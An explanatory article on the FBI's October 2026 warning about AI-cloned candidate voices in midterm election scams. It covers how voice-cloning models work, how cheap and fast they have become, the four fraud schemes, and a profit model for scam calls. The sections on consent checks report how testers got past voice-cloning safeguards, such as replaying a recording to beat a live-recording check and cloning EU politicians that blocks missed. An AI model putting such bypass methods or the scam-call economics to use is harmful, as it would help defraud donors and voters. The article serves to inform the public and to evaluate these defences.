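# AI-cloned candidate voices and the FBI's October 2026 warning about midterm election scams

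## What the FBI warned of on 15 October 2026

On 15 October 2026, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) warned that scammers could use the coming midterm elections to take people's money and personal data. In the same notice, it wrote that scammers use AI to generate realistic voices that impersonate candidates. These voice clones are synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person. Fraudsters can also use them to pose as relatives, officials or other public figures. Candidates are obvious subjects because they often speak in public and their campaigns ask strangers for money by phone, text message and email.

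Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. In 2026 voters elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Election day was 3 November, nineteen days after the FBI's notice.

The notice is a public service announcement (PSA), a numbered warning that the FBI issues through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its number, I-101526-3-PSA, contains the month, day and year and marks it as the third election PSA that the FBI released that day. IC3 describes itself as the central hub for reporting cyber-enabled crime. People who have lost money or data file complaints on its website, and IC3 may pass them to federal, state, local or foreign police. The FBI also compiles statistics from the complaints. Reported losses rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024.

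### What the wording commits the FBI to

The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) is a short text that opens by warning that scammers "could exploit the 2026 US Midterm Election" to commit financial fraud. It adds that the same schemes have already exploited state and local elections. The FBI describes scammers as already exploiting the midterms only in the title, which repeats a formula it had used two years earlier.

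The warning's second paragraph introduces AI and drops the earlier "could". The FBI writes, "Scammers also exploit artificial intelligence (AI) tools to generate highly realistic voices", and adds images and written messages to the list. It says scammers use these to impersonate candidates, campaigns, government bodies and people the victim trusts. The FBI states this as fact, but describes a general practice without tying it to a date or a particular election.

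The sentence also combines three kinds of output (voices, images and written messages) with four kinds of impersonated party. That makes twelve pairings, and the cloned candidate voice is only one of them. The sentence would cover a chatbot-written email from an invented county election office, as well as a senator's cloned voice asking for a donation. A reader cannot tell which pairings the FBI knows from complaints and which it included because the tools allow them.

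The FBI is concerned about AI because its realism makes the schemes harder to detect. Victims are then more likely to lose money or give away personally identifiable information (PII), meaning data such as a name, birth date, address or Social Security number that someone else can use to impersonate them. The warning's discussion of AI is two sentences long.

Most of the rest of the warning describes four frauds: an "investment pool" that promises donors a payout if their candidate wins, false appeals on behalf of political action committees (PACs), online sales of campaign merchandise that never arrives, and fake notices about voter registration. A PAC is an organisation that raises and spends money on elections. A super PAC can raise unlimited sums but cannot give money to candidates.

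The FBI does not mention AI or voices in any of the four descriptions, so it is unclear which of the frauds, if any, scammers carry out with a cloned voice. The merchandise fraud takes place online and the registration notice comes by text message or email, so neither needs anyone to speak. The FBI does not say how scammers contact victims for the investment pool or the false PAC appeal. A phone call in a candidate's voice would suit both, but this is a guess based on how the schemes work, and the FBI reports no such call.

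The October alert covers phone calls only briefly. The FBI advises caution about unsolicited calls, texts, emails and surveys, and asks victims to report the number that contacted them. The alert does not use the terms "robocall" or "caller ID spoofing", which are both common in discussions of voice fraud. A robocall is an automatically placed call that plays a recorded or artificial voice, so one cloned message can reach thousands of phones. Caller ID spoofing makes a false number or name appear on the recipient's phone. The FBI had covered spoofing a month earlier in *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), which the October alert links to. It described scammers who display the real phone numbers of well-known agencies, including IC3.

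### An update of the 2024 alert

The FBI presents the October 2026 warning as an update of its 29 October 2024 warning, *Scammers Exploit 2024 US General Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes*. Much of the text is the same, with some phrasing tidied. Both versions refer donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign finance, to look up a committee before they give.

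| | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Days before the vote | 7 | 19 |
| Opening claim | Warns about "scammers exploiting" the election | Scammers "could exploit" the election |
| AI | No mention | Two sentences on voices, images and written messages |
| Frauds | Investment pool, false PAC appeal, merchandise, voter registration | The same four |
| Tips | Five | Six; the new one is to confirm that contact details belong to the organisation in question |
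| Advice on PACs | Check FEC registration, since some scam PACs do register | The same, plus a look at the filings for high administrative costs |
| Help for victims aged 60 or over | Number of a Justice Department hotline | None |
| Cases, complaints, losses | None | None |

The passage on AI is the obvious addition to the 2026 election-scam alert. The FBI had already published a PSA on criminals' use of generative AI for financial fraud in December 2024, five weeks after its earlier election warning. The new passage might mean that election scammers had started using AI since the earlier election warning, but it might equally mean that the FBI updated the alert to match its other warnings. Nothing in the alert shows which explanation is correct.

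Even so, the FBI described all four frauds in 2024 without mentioning AI, and in 2026 it did not add a fifth that depends on AI. Its account therefore suggests that AI makes old frauds more convincing. The one new tip is consistent with this, since it applies to any impostor, whether or not the voice is synthetic.

The opening verb also became more tentative, which a reader of the press coverage would not expect. In 2024 the FBI wrote that scammers were exploiting the election, while in 2026 it wrote that they could exploit it. This single edit is weak evidence, since it may only reflect that the 2026 alert came earlier in the year. But it gives some reason to doubt that the FBI issued the update because it had seen a wave of new fraud.

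### What is missing

The FBI does not name any candidate whose voice scammers have copied or describe a specific case. It also gives no figures for victims or losses, either for election fraud as a whole or for the part that involves AI. A PSA can warn people without these details, though the FBI does sometimes include figures in such notices.

The FBI's September alert on impostors who pose as police and officials is a good comparison. It reported that IC3 received nearly 61,000 such complaints between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion, or roughly $26,000 per complaint. It also gave figures for narrower categories, including 496 complaints about supposedly expiring passports and licences, with losses of a little over $348,000. IC3 can evidently count quite small categories, but even in September the FBI gave no figures for scams that used AI. It wrote only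 that the technology lets scammers appear as officials on video calls.

The lack of a count could mean that there are few such frauds or that there are many that nobody recognised. IC3 learns of a fraud when somebody complains, and a donor who still believes that the candidate really called has no reason to complain. A donor who does find out may be unable to say whether the voice came from a model or a good mimic.

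The FBI has reported actual use of cloned voices in a related kind of scam. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *FBI Warns of Increase in AI-Generated Impersonations of Senior U.S. Officials* (2025), the bureau announced on 19 December 2025 that impostors had been posing since 2023 as senior state officials, White House and cabinet officials, and members of Congress. They sent AI-generated voice messages and texts, moved the conversation to an encrypted messaging app, and then asked for things such as copies of personal documents or a wire transfer. In tips accompanying the alert, the FBI (2025) advised families to agree on a secret word or phrase to verify one another's identity, a precaution missing from the October 2026 list.

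Every House seat was on the ballot in November 2026, so some of the members of Congress these impostors imitated may also have been candidates. This is the closest the FBI's recent warnings come to direct evidence of the midterm scams, but the targets included officials' relatives and acquaintances, and asking them for documents or a wire transfer is a different operation from asking the public for campaign donations.

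### How the press reported the alert

The day after the warning, the security news site Help Net Security published *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026), whose full headline adds "ahead of 2026 midterms". The article is more careful than its headline. Markovic quotes the "could exploit" sentence in full and paraphrases the AI passage accurately. The phrase "cloned voice" appears in the body only in a comment from Max Gannon, a manager at the email security company Cofense, who argues that AI has removed the clumsy mistakes that used to help people recognise these scams.

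On 19 October the technology site TechRadar published *FBI warns of torrent of scams and deepfakes* (Collins, 2026). A deepfake is AI-made audio, image or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. The FBI uses neither "clone" nor "deepfake" in its warning.

The word "clone" is defensible. A highly realistic AI voice that impersonates a candidate is a voice clone by any ordinary definition, and the FBI writes without hedging that scammers generate voices to impersonate people, listing candidates first. Readers would be right to conclude from the headline that the FBI regards this as a real fraud technique.

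The Help Net Security headline combines the general sentence about AI with the conditional sentence about the midterms. The result is a claim the FBI did not make, that scammers were cloning candidates' voices in the weeks before this vote. The word "torrent" has even less support, since the alert contains no measure of volume.

Two other FBI notices describe operations already under way, but the midterm alert contains no comparable statement. On 5 December 2026, the FBI warned of attacks on government bodies and companies, stating that hackers had conducted AI-enabled campaigns "since at least October 2026" (quoted in Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Its September alert on false officials refers to "ongoing widespread fraud schemes" and supports this with complaints.

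The "voter data" sought in the fraud that the FBI describes is personally identifiable information (PII) taken from one person at a time, not the voter rolls that states maintain. A text message or email tells the recipient that they have no valid registration and links to an imitation of a state website, which collects whatever PII the person types in. According to the bureau, the purpose is identity theft and perhaps further fraud against the same victim. The scheme it describes does not involve breaking into an election system or using a candidate's voice.

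### The other election alerts of that week

The midterm scam warning was one of three PSAs on the election that the FBI released on 15 October. In I-101526-PSA, the FBI (2026) asked the public to report threats against election workers, whom it defines broadly, from a state's chief election officer to a volunteer at a polling station. In I-101526-2-PSA, the FBI (2026) listed federal election crimes, including vote buying, illegal contributions, and lying about the time, place or manner of an election to keep qualified voters from voting. A cloned voice could be used to commit the last of these crimes, though the FBI does not mention AI in either alert.

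The FBI warned about AI again the next day, in a joint alert with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps defend election systems and other infrastructure. The alert, which IC3 lists as *Cyber Threat Actors Use a Variety of Techniques to Target Election and Campaign Officials*, is about phishing, in which attackers pose as a trusted sender to obtain passwords, data or money. Phishing by text is usually called smishing. EconoTimes' *FBI, CISA Warn of AI Cyber Threats Ahead of US Midterms* (2026) reported that the agencies addressed election administrators, candidates and campaign organisations as well as the public. The agencies warned that attackers may use AI to write emails and texts that seem to come from election authorities or campaigns.

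The two warnings are easy to confuse because both concern AI, impersonation and the midterms. The fraud alert of 15 October is for donors and voters who might lose money or PII. The joint alert is more about people with access to campaign or election systems, whose passwords an attacker could use to get in. EconoTimes describes only written messages. *Election Officials Flagged as High-Value Targets in New Federal Cyber Alert*, a personal blog post by Mchunu (2026), also attributes a point about deepfake audio and video to the agencies, but it is a second-hand rewrite and deserves little weight.

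In their joint alert, the agencies wrote of advances in "super intelligence", as EconoTimes noted. The term ordinarily refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but here it means AI. President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that the order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications.

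Agencies complied unevenly with the order. The FBI still wrote "artificial intelligence (AI)" in its fraud alert sixteen days after it, switched to the new term in the joint alert a day later, and was writing "SI-enabled" by December. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that month that other agencies had not settled on a term either. A search for "AI" in federal warnings from this period will find the alert about candidates' voices but may miss the phishing alert that followed it.

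## How an AI system copies a candidate's voice

Text-to-speech cloning software uses a recording of a person to generate speech from new text in that person's voice. A related technique, voice conversion, starts from live speech instead of text and replaces the speaker's voice with someone else's. The FBI's phrase "highly realistic voices" could refer to the output of either technique.

### From a recording to new speech

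A cloning system first turns a short recording into numbers that describe how the speaker sounds. A second model uses those numbers and the text to be spoken to produce a compact description of the speech, which a decoder turns into sound.

Older systems described a speaker's voice with a single list of numbers, and the likeness dropped sharply for anyone outside the training data. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) attributed this to limited training data, since developers had trained such systems on 600 hours of speech or less. Some developers did the extra work of retraining part of the model for each new speaker.

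Wang and colleagues at Microsoft built VALL-E, a system that works more like the language models behind chatbots. It predicts the next piece of sound, much as a language model predicts the next word or part of a word. To do this, it needs speech represented as a limited set of symbols, or tokens. Raw audio is a poor fit because each second of the kind of recording VALL-E uses contains 24,000 measurements, each with 65,536 possible values.

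The team therefore used a neural codec, a program that compresses audio. It divides each second into 75 frames and describes every frame with eight tokens, each chosen from a list of 1,024. This reduces a three-second sample from 72,000 measurements to 1,800 tokens. The first token gives a rough version of the frame, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. The early tokens hold most of the information about broad properties such as the speaker's identity, and the later ones hold most of the fine acoustic detail.

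VALL-E generates the first token of each frame in order. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of a whole sequence is

$$p(c_1,\dots,c_T \mid x,\tilde{c})=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(c_t \mid c_{<t},\tilde{c},x)$$

Here $c_t$ is the token for frame $t$, $c_{<t}$ is the sequence of tokens before it, $T$ is the number of frames, $\tilde{c}$ is the set of tokens from the recorded sample, and $x$ is the text, spelled out as speech sounds. The vertical bar means "given", and $\prod$ multiplies the probabilities for all the frames together. At every step, the model estimates which token is likely to come next, given the text, the sample and the speech so far. A second model then fills in the other seven tokens of each frame, and the codec's decoder produces the sound.

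The model learns to imitate voices even though the formula has no term for imitation. It trains on 60,000 hours of English speech from more than 7,000 people. In such recordings, the person speaking usually keeps speaking for at least another second, so the most likely continuation of a sample is more speech in the same voice. To clone a voice, the software places the sample and its transcript before the new text, and the model continues as if the speaker had kept reading.

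Listeners rated VALL-E's speech about as natural as real recordings on one of two test sets. Its developers at Microsoft described the successor, *VALL-E 2* (2024), as the first system of this kind to reach human parity. Claburn reported in *The Register* that Microsoft withheld it from the public because of the risk of misuse.

### Changing a live speaker's voice

Voice conversion has to separate what someone says from who is saying it. Wang and colleagues describe a type of speech token that keeps the content of an utterance but discards most of the speaker's identity. A system can combine these tokens with a description of another speaker to generate the same words in that person's voice.

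For a scammer, the two methods differ mainly in how much labour they require. Text-to-speech needs only a script, and a robocall can deliver the recording. Voice conversion needs a person on every call, but that person can listen, improvise and answer questions. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Brookman, 2025), Senate testimony on behalf of Consumer Reports, said that the latest models could swap a voice in real time and that overseas criminal groups were already using such tools on Americans, including in romance scams.

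### What systems could do by 2026

In 2023, VALL-E needed only three seconds of speech to copy a voice. A convincing clone takes "a few seconds" of audio, according to a commentary in Fortune (2025). The commercial service Speechify accepts clips of 5 to 60 seconds, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). In it, the advocacy group asks state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection regulator, to act against the company.

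Progress since then has been clearer in languages, speed and size. *X-Voice* (2026) presents a fairly small model that can make a cloned voice speak 30 languages without needing a transcript of the voice sample. With such a model, an impostor could address Spanish-speaking voters in the voice of a candidate who speaks only English. Those voters would have no genuine Spanish recording of the candidate to compare with the fake.

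Newer systems have also outperformed some established commercial ones. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports a test by the model's developers, who cloned two recognised speakers in each language and asked people to compare the results with those of Flash v2.5, a model from the voice company ElevenLabs. The raters preferred Voxtral in 68.4% of comparisons overall and 60.8% in English. *FireRedTTS3* (2026) reports that its new model had the lowest average error rate in a test across 24 languages, meaning that speech-recognition software misheard it least. The model's Chinese clones scored 84.2% for similarity to the original speaker, against 67.7% for ElevenLabs.

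These systems no longer need a data centre. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice-cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Its codec uses 15 frames per second of audio, a fifth as many as VALL-E, so the model has fewer steps to compute. Its word error rate averaged 6.71% across 55 sets of test recordings in various languages, 20 of them made outside controlled conditions. The developers described this as competitive with larger and slower models.

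Voice cloning is also inexpensive. Of the six products Consumer Reports tested in 2025, ElevenLabs cost $5, Resemble AI cost $1 and the other four were free, according to Gülen's (2025) article on the study in Dataconomy. Speechify's cheapest plan with cloning was $19 a month in 2026, though the Consumer Federation of America found that the company charges for a full year at once.

### Why candidates are easy to copy

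Debates, interviews, advertisements and speeches leave hours of a candidate's voice in public. A cloning system needs only a small part of this audio, so the extra recordings mainly give an impostor a choice of samples. Wang and colleagues found that VALL-E, a voice-cloning system, reproduced the sample's emotion and the echo of the room. An impostor can therefore look for an urgent clip to make an urgent appeal, or use a quiet interview to get a confidential tone.

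Copying a candidate's voice takes little work. For its 2024 report *Attack of the Voice Clones*, the advocacy group Center for Countering Digital Hate copied the voices of eight American, British and European Union politicians, using one public video of each. The samples were two minutes long, according to Global News.

Voters also know the voices of prominent candidates, so a caller who sounds right is easier to believe. But they know very little about how a candidate would talk to them personally, which leaves them with less to check than the target of a family scam has. Brookman quotes a woman in New York who heard a voice exactly like her grandson's but knew at once that it was false, because the caller said "Gramma" and her grandson calls her "Gramma Beth".

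People also don't expect a conversation when a candidate calls, because campaigns routinely send recorded messages. A candidate can talk for thirty seconds and hang up and still seem normal, which would not be true of a grandson.

### From a recording to a conversation

A recorded message keeps playing even if a donor interrupts to ask which committee will receive the money. With voice conversion, a human operator can answer in the cloned voice. An AI agent could answer without an operator. Each time the listener speaks, the agent transcribes the words, has a language model write a reply, and speaks it in the cloned voice.

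Organisations already use these components for legitimate election services. In *Strengthening and protecting elections* (2026), ElevenLabs describes supplying speech recognition and synthetic speech to Brazil's Superior Electoral Court so that citizens could ask its information assistant questions aloud. By 2024, consumer products had combined a language model with cloned political voices. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate gave Invideo AI one sentence about bomb threats at polling stations, the tool wrote a one-minute message and voiced it in a clone of Joe Biden's voice, with his habits of speech.

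Delay is the main technical difficulty, since a long pause before each answer would sound odd. *FlashTTS* (2026) reports a 49% speed-up over an earlier system, CosyVoice2, with a slightly lower error rate but a small loss of likeness, from 0.743 to 0.713 on an automatic similarity score. Like the real-time speed of ZONOS3-Mini, this speed-up applies only to the speaking stage. A person on the phone would also wait for the transcription and for the language model's reply.

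There is less evidence of criminal use. The Fortune commentary says that some major retailers receive more than 1,000 AI-generated scam calls a day, but this figure does not separate conversational agents from recordings, or clones of real people from invented voices. It shows that fraudsters use synthetic speech in large numbers of calls, but not that anyone has used a candidate's cloned voice to hold a conversation with a donor.

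### Consent checks and blocked voices

A company that runs a cloning model on its own servers receives every sample and script, so it can refuse some of them. In March 2025, Consumer Reports published *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, an assessment of how well six companies did this. Its researchers chose free or cheap products with a range of safeguards and tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio. They succeeded easily with four of the six, which required users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the right to clone the voice.

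The table shows these results next to those from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which tested four of the same products a year earlier.

| Product | Consent step, March 2025 | Name or email enough to open an account | Convincing clones of politicians, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Declaration only | No | 14 of 40 |
| Speechify | Declaration only | Yes | 40 of 40 |
| PlayHT | Declaration only | Yes | 40 of 40 |
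| Lovo | Declaration only | Yes | Not tested |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | No | Not tested |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Yes | 34 of 40 |

The two stricter products were not secure. NBC Miami reported that researchers got past Resemble AI's live-recording rule by playing a recording from a computer. This is why some press accounts count five weak products where Consumer Reports counts four. Descript required a specific spoken statement, which is hard to fake without a voice clone from another service, so its check depended partly on its competitors' safeguards. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had used this method in 2024 against Descript, Invideo AI and Veed.

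Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the Consumer Reports study was small and relied partly on what companies said about themselves, and that not all of them replied. The test also used an employee's voice, so it could not show whether a company would have stopped a clone of a candidate.

In the 2024 study, researchers asked six tools to voice five false statements as each of the eight politicians, and judged 193 of the 240 attempts convincing. Only ElevenLabs systematically blocked political voices. It refused all 25 attempts on the five American and British politicians, but produced 14 convincing clips in 15 attempts on the three EU politicians. The researchers judged the clips themselves, so the 80% success rate is approximate, but the refusal counts do not depend on their judgment.

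ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden call in New Hampshire in 2024, now says that its "No Go Voices" system covers political candidates and that it expands the list as new elections begin. It does not publish the list or an error rate. A midterm election has hundreds of congressional races and many more for state and local office, and a candidate for county office is probably less likely to be on the list than a senator. Fewer voters know the county candidate's voice, too, so a cruder copy might fool them.

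ElevenLabs also describes a "Voice CAPTCHA", which compares the uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. This is a better design than having the user read a fixed statement, because nobody can prepare a recording in advance. The company does not specify which of its cloning products require the check, so it is unclear whether the check closes the gap Consumer Reports found.

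A script requirement can also go unenforced. In its July 2026 complaint, the Consumer Federation of America reported that Speechify now asked users to read a text aloud but accepted a recording of entirely different words. Users could also skip the step by uploading a file. The testers cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it deliver the New Hampshire message. Speechify also voiced their scripts for well-known scams without a warning. The complaint is advocacy and covers only one company, but its tests are simple and a regulator could repeat them.

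ElevenLabs says it can trace an existing clip to the account that made it, and it adds a watermark to its audio. But an account doesn't necessarily identify a person, and four of the six companies in the 2025 assessment required only a name or an email address. For this reason, Consumer Reports recommended that companies also collect credit card details.

### Models that anyone can download

All these measures apply only when the user goes through a company's service. Clark and colleagues released ZONOS3-Mini's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the code to run and train it. Someone who runs the model on a laptop doesn't open an account or upload a sample, so no company can compare the voice with a list of candidates or keep a record of the clip. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports assessment, conceded to Claburn in 2025 that open-source cloning software complicates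 the case for safeguards.

Brookman argued for these checks because scammers mostly use commercial products, many of them free or cheap, instead of building their own. Companies still have that reason to check, since many fraudsters will take whatever is easiest. But the argument was stronger when making a good clone required someone else's servers. If every commercial service adopted strict checks tomorrow, the checks would stop impostors who are unwilling to install a program, while the others could keep using models they had already downloaded.

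## How the scams turn a false identity into money or personal data

Three of the four election frauds in the FBI's October alert take money directly, and the fourth collects personal data that criminals can use later. The FBI does not connect any of them to a cloned voice, so any account of how a clone could aid them is an inference.

### The campaign investment pool

In the first fraud, scammers ask people to put money into a pool tied to a candidate. According to the FBI, they promise a guaranteed return once the candidate wins and offer victims a larger share of the payout for recruiting others. Victims pay because they believe they are donating and investing at the same time, but a campaign donation does not grow in value and the donor does not get it back.

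Victims don't expect a payout until after the election, so the organisers can collect money for weeks or months before anyone complains. If the candidate loses, victims may not expect a payout at all. The organisers also reach people who would ignore a stranger, because a friend who has already paid invites them.

A cloned voice could make the pool seem official, for example in a recorded message that thanks early "investors". The FBI has not reported this, but its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a similar scam, in which fraudulent investment clubs use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, chief executives and other trusted figures. IC3 received about 1,600 complaints about investment clubs in 2025, with losses of $160 million, or roughly $100,000 per complaint. The FBI does not say how many of those clubs used AI.

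### The false PAC

In the second fraud, scammers ask for a donation to a PAC, a super PAC or a candidate's own committee, but they have no connection with it and keep the money. They probably get the victim's card details as well. A genuine donor receives nothing in return except perhaps a receipt, so receiving nothing is unlikely to make the victim suspicious.

Some organisers register a real PAC, collect donations in its name, and spend nearly all the money on themselves and on more fundraising. The FBI's advice to look at a PAC's filings addresses this version of the scam, which is also the one prosecutors have taken to court.

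Matthew Tunstall, Robert Reyes and Kyle Davies ran two such PACs from 2016 until at least April 2017. One claimed to support the Republican presidential nominee and the other the Democratic nominee. The Justice Department's *Three Individuals Sentenced for Soliciting Millions of Dollars in Contributions* reports that they raised about $4 million through robocalls and radio and internet advertisements. The men used the money to enrich themselves and pay for more false appeals. To hide some of it, Tunstall and Reyes had a vendor withdraw about $353,000 more than the PACs owed it and pay the excess to shell companies the two men controlled. In 2023 Tunstall received ten years in prison, Reyes seven years in prison and Davies five years of probation.

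Campaign experts told Steck and Kaczynski (*Scam PAC operator uncovered by CNN’s KFile sentenced to 10 years*) that prosecutors bring fewer than a handful of these cases a year, and only the most egregious. The sums can be much larger than Tunstall's. A former treasurer of several PACs received 30 months of home detention for a scheme that raised millions from small donors, many of whom thought they were supporting veterans (Bishop, 2025, *PAC Treasurer Avoids Prison For $26.4M Fundraising Fraud*).

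Tunstall's later PACs are more relevant to voice cloning because they used a candidate's real voice. CNN (2019) reported that calls from his Support American Leaders PAC began with clips of Donald Trump and ended with a request for money. Tunstall blamed a technical error and said the PAC had stopped using such calls. According to a later CNN investigation carried by KION, he then built the most prolific political robocall campaign in the country. An excerpt published by Common Cause reports that two PACs he founded in 2018 and 2019 had raised $3.4 million and made billions of robocalls, almost all with recorded clips of Trump's public statements. The PACs had paid Tunstall at least $738,000, and CNN noted that no firm rule limits how much a PAC's operator may take.

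*CLC Uncovers Two “Scam PACs” Defrauding Donors* describes complaints that the Campaign Legal Center, an election watchdog, filed with the FEC in April 2024. The group alleged that two more PACs had taken millions of dollars from donors with robocalls that also began with a clip of Trump's voice.

A caller using real clips can only play things the politician has already said in public, so the request for money in Tunstall's calls had to come from somewhere else. With a clone, the caller could name the PAC, ask for a specific sum and set a deadline in the candidate's voice. This use of cloning is an inference, but it would require only a small change to an existing fraud. Scam PACs can also succeed without AI, as Tunstall's did when they raised millions with ordinary recordings.

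### Merchandise that never arrives

In the third fraud, scammers claim to sell political merchandise and never ship it. The FBI does not describe how buyers find the sellers, but it is likely through an advertisement or a search result. The buyer pays and probably gives a name, an address and card details, as with any online order. The scammer keeps the money and spends nothing on stock or postage. Someone who loses $25 on a campaign cap may not bother to complain.

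A cloned voice would add little to this fraud. Scammers could use it to narrate an advertisement urging supporters to buy, but the candidate's name, picture and slogan already make a shop look official, and anyone can copy those from the real campaign's website.

### The false voter registration page

In the fourth fraud, a text or email sends voters to an imitation of a state registration website. The pretext works well because a real registration form asks for much of what an identity thief needs, such as a birth date, an address and a driver's licence number or part of a Social Security number. Voters expect to give these details when they register.

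Scammers make money from personal data only when someone uses it. For example, a caller who knows a person's birth date and address can more convincingly claim to be from a bank or government office.

This fraud also needs a website with a believable address. PBS News' *Why a surge of election-related websites could spell rising cyber threats* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found about 1,300 newly registered domains containing "election" and about 2,957 containing "vote" in January 2026. These counts cover only one month, so they don't show whether registrations were speeding up. They also aren't limited to fraudulent sites, since campaigns, civic groups and news organisations register election-themed addresses too, and a simple search for "vote" would also find words such as "devoted".

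A recorded call in a candidate's cloned voice could prepare victims for the link by telling supporters that their registrations have lapsed and that a text message will follow. However, this fraud relies on the state's authority rather than the candidate's. Few voters know what their state's election director sounds like, so an invented official with an ordinary synthetic voice would probably work just as well.

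### What a familiar voice could be worth

For the frauds that take money directly, a simple formula shows where a cloned voice might matter:

$$\text{profit} = N \times r \times a - N \times c$$

Here $N$ is the number of people the scammer contacts, $r$ is the share of them who pay, $a$ is the average payment and $c$ is the cost of each contact. The formula leaves out fixed costs, refunds and the risk of prison.

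Suppose a call centre rings 10,000 people on behalf of a fake PAC, and those who donate give $60 on average. All these numbers are invented.

| Invented scenario | Share who pay | Cost per call | Income | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human callers with their own voices | 1% | $0.50 | $6,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Human callers with the candidate's cloned voice | 1.5% | $0.50 | $9,000 | $5,000 | $4,000 |
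| AI agents with an ordinary voice | 1% | $0.05 | $6,000 | $500 | $5,500 |
| AI agents with the candidate's cloned voice | 1.5% | $0.05 | $9,000 | $500 | $8,500 |

With human callers, the familiar voice raises the response rate by half but quadruples the profit, because the first donations only cover the cost of the calls and all later donations are profit.

Automation also lowers the scammer's break-even point, which is the share of people called who must pay to cover the cost of the calls. This share equals the cost of a call divided by the average payment. It is 0.83% with human callers, or about one person in 120, and 0.083% with AI agents, or one in 1,200. Calling people who are very unlikely to give becomes worthwhile, so more people receive the calls. The agents don't have to be convincing, because if only 0.25% of people paid, a quarter of the human callers' rate, the scammer would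 still make $1,000 on 10,000 calls. Software can also make far more calls than that.

Richard Zeitlin, who owned telemarketing businesses, raised the response rate without AI. According to the Justice Department, he told employees to change their scripts so that PACs sounded like charities that help people directly, because donors would then be more likely to give. His businesses typically kept about 90% of the donations, and in some instances all of them. He pleaded guilty in September 2024 and later received 121 months in prison and an order to forfeit $8.9 million.

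Tunstall's robocalls already cost very little per contact. If "billions" of calls means at least two billion, the $3.4 million his PACs raised comes to less than a fifth of a cent per call. At the hypothetical price of five cents a call, he would have spent at least $100 million. AI agents would therefore save money mainly for scammers who now employ people. A scammer who already uses robocalls has almost no costs left to cut and would gain from a voice clone only if more people paid.

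It is uncertain whether a candidate's voice would persuade more people to donate. Tunstall kept using Trump's voice for years, which suggests he thought it helped, but his PACs' totals do not show how much they would have raised without it. Some people might also doubt that a senator would call them personally.

### Real campaigns send similar messages

Genuine campaigns send urgent messages and ask strangers for money, both common warning signs of fraud. LMU Pressbooks' *Accessible Transcript* (2024) reproduces a fundraising text from Katie Porter's campaign for the US Senate in California. The text begins "Katie Porter here" and describes a crisis in which Porter is in third place, only the top two candidates will advance, and an opponent has $35 million in the bank. A scammer could copy such a text and change only the payment link. It would also work as a script for a cloned voice because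 it is written in the first person.

Some campaigns now also use AI bots that companies train to sound like the candidate and to text with thousands of voters at once (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, NPR). A person almost always writes the first message, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. The bots gather information about what each voter wants, which campaigns can use in later messages.

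One of these companies, Convos, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It aimed for more than 100 in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July. Its chief executive, Tom Carroll, told Javaid that the bots reply within 30 seconds in any language. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* says that Convos trains its models entirely on material such as a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points. Voters can text the number again at any time during the campaign.

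Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another company in the field, told Javaid that 5 to 10% of recipients reply to these messages and that 10 to 20% of those, or 0.5 to 2% of all recipients, go on to exchange ten or more texts. The company also reported 20,000 to 30,000 conversations from 2.5 million texts, or about 1%, which fits if it counts only the longer exchanges as conversations. These are a vendor's own figures, and people who chat with a bot don't necessarily give money. But a scammer with the same software could expect some strangers to talk at length with a machine that imitates a candidate.

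AI can also personalise a campaign's letters. Government Technology reported that Kloiber, a Democratic congressional candidate, worked with a friend to build an app from large amounts of Kloiber's writing and speech. The app tailored letters to voters' work, neighbourhood and voting history, and tens of thousands of voters received them with Kloiber's signature.

All these examples involve text, so they do not show that campaigns use cloned voices to ask for money. But these texts make it normal for voters to receive messages that imitate a candidate's style, come from an unfamiliar number and answer questions immediately. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland who received up to five political messages a day, told Javaid that she had no idea who was on the other end.

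Campaigns in North Dakota and California have to disclose in their first message that they are using a virtual assistant, but a scammer can leave the disclosure out. The companies told Javaid that their clients prefer not to publicise their use of bots, so voters may also struggle to check whether a campaign really uses one.

### Losses reported to the FBI

The FBI's annual report gives the best available count of online fraud in the United States, though it covers 2025, which was not a federal election year. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints that year, and reported losses rose 26% to $20.877 billion. The report also counts complaints that refer to AI. The table gives the totals and the categories closest to the four election frauds.

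| Category, 2025 | Complaints | Losses | Complaints that mention AI | Losses in those complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | 22,364 | $893.3 million |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.649 billion | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $797.9 million | 260 | $7.1 million |
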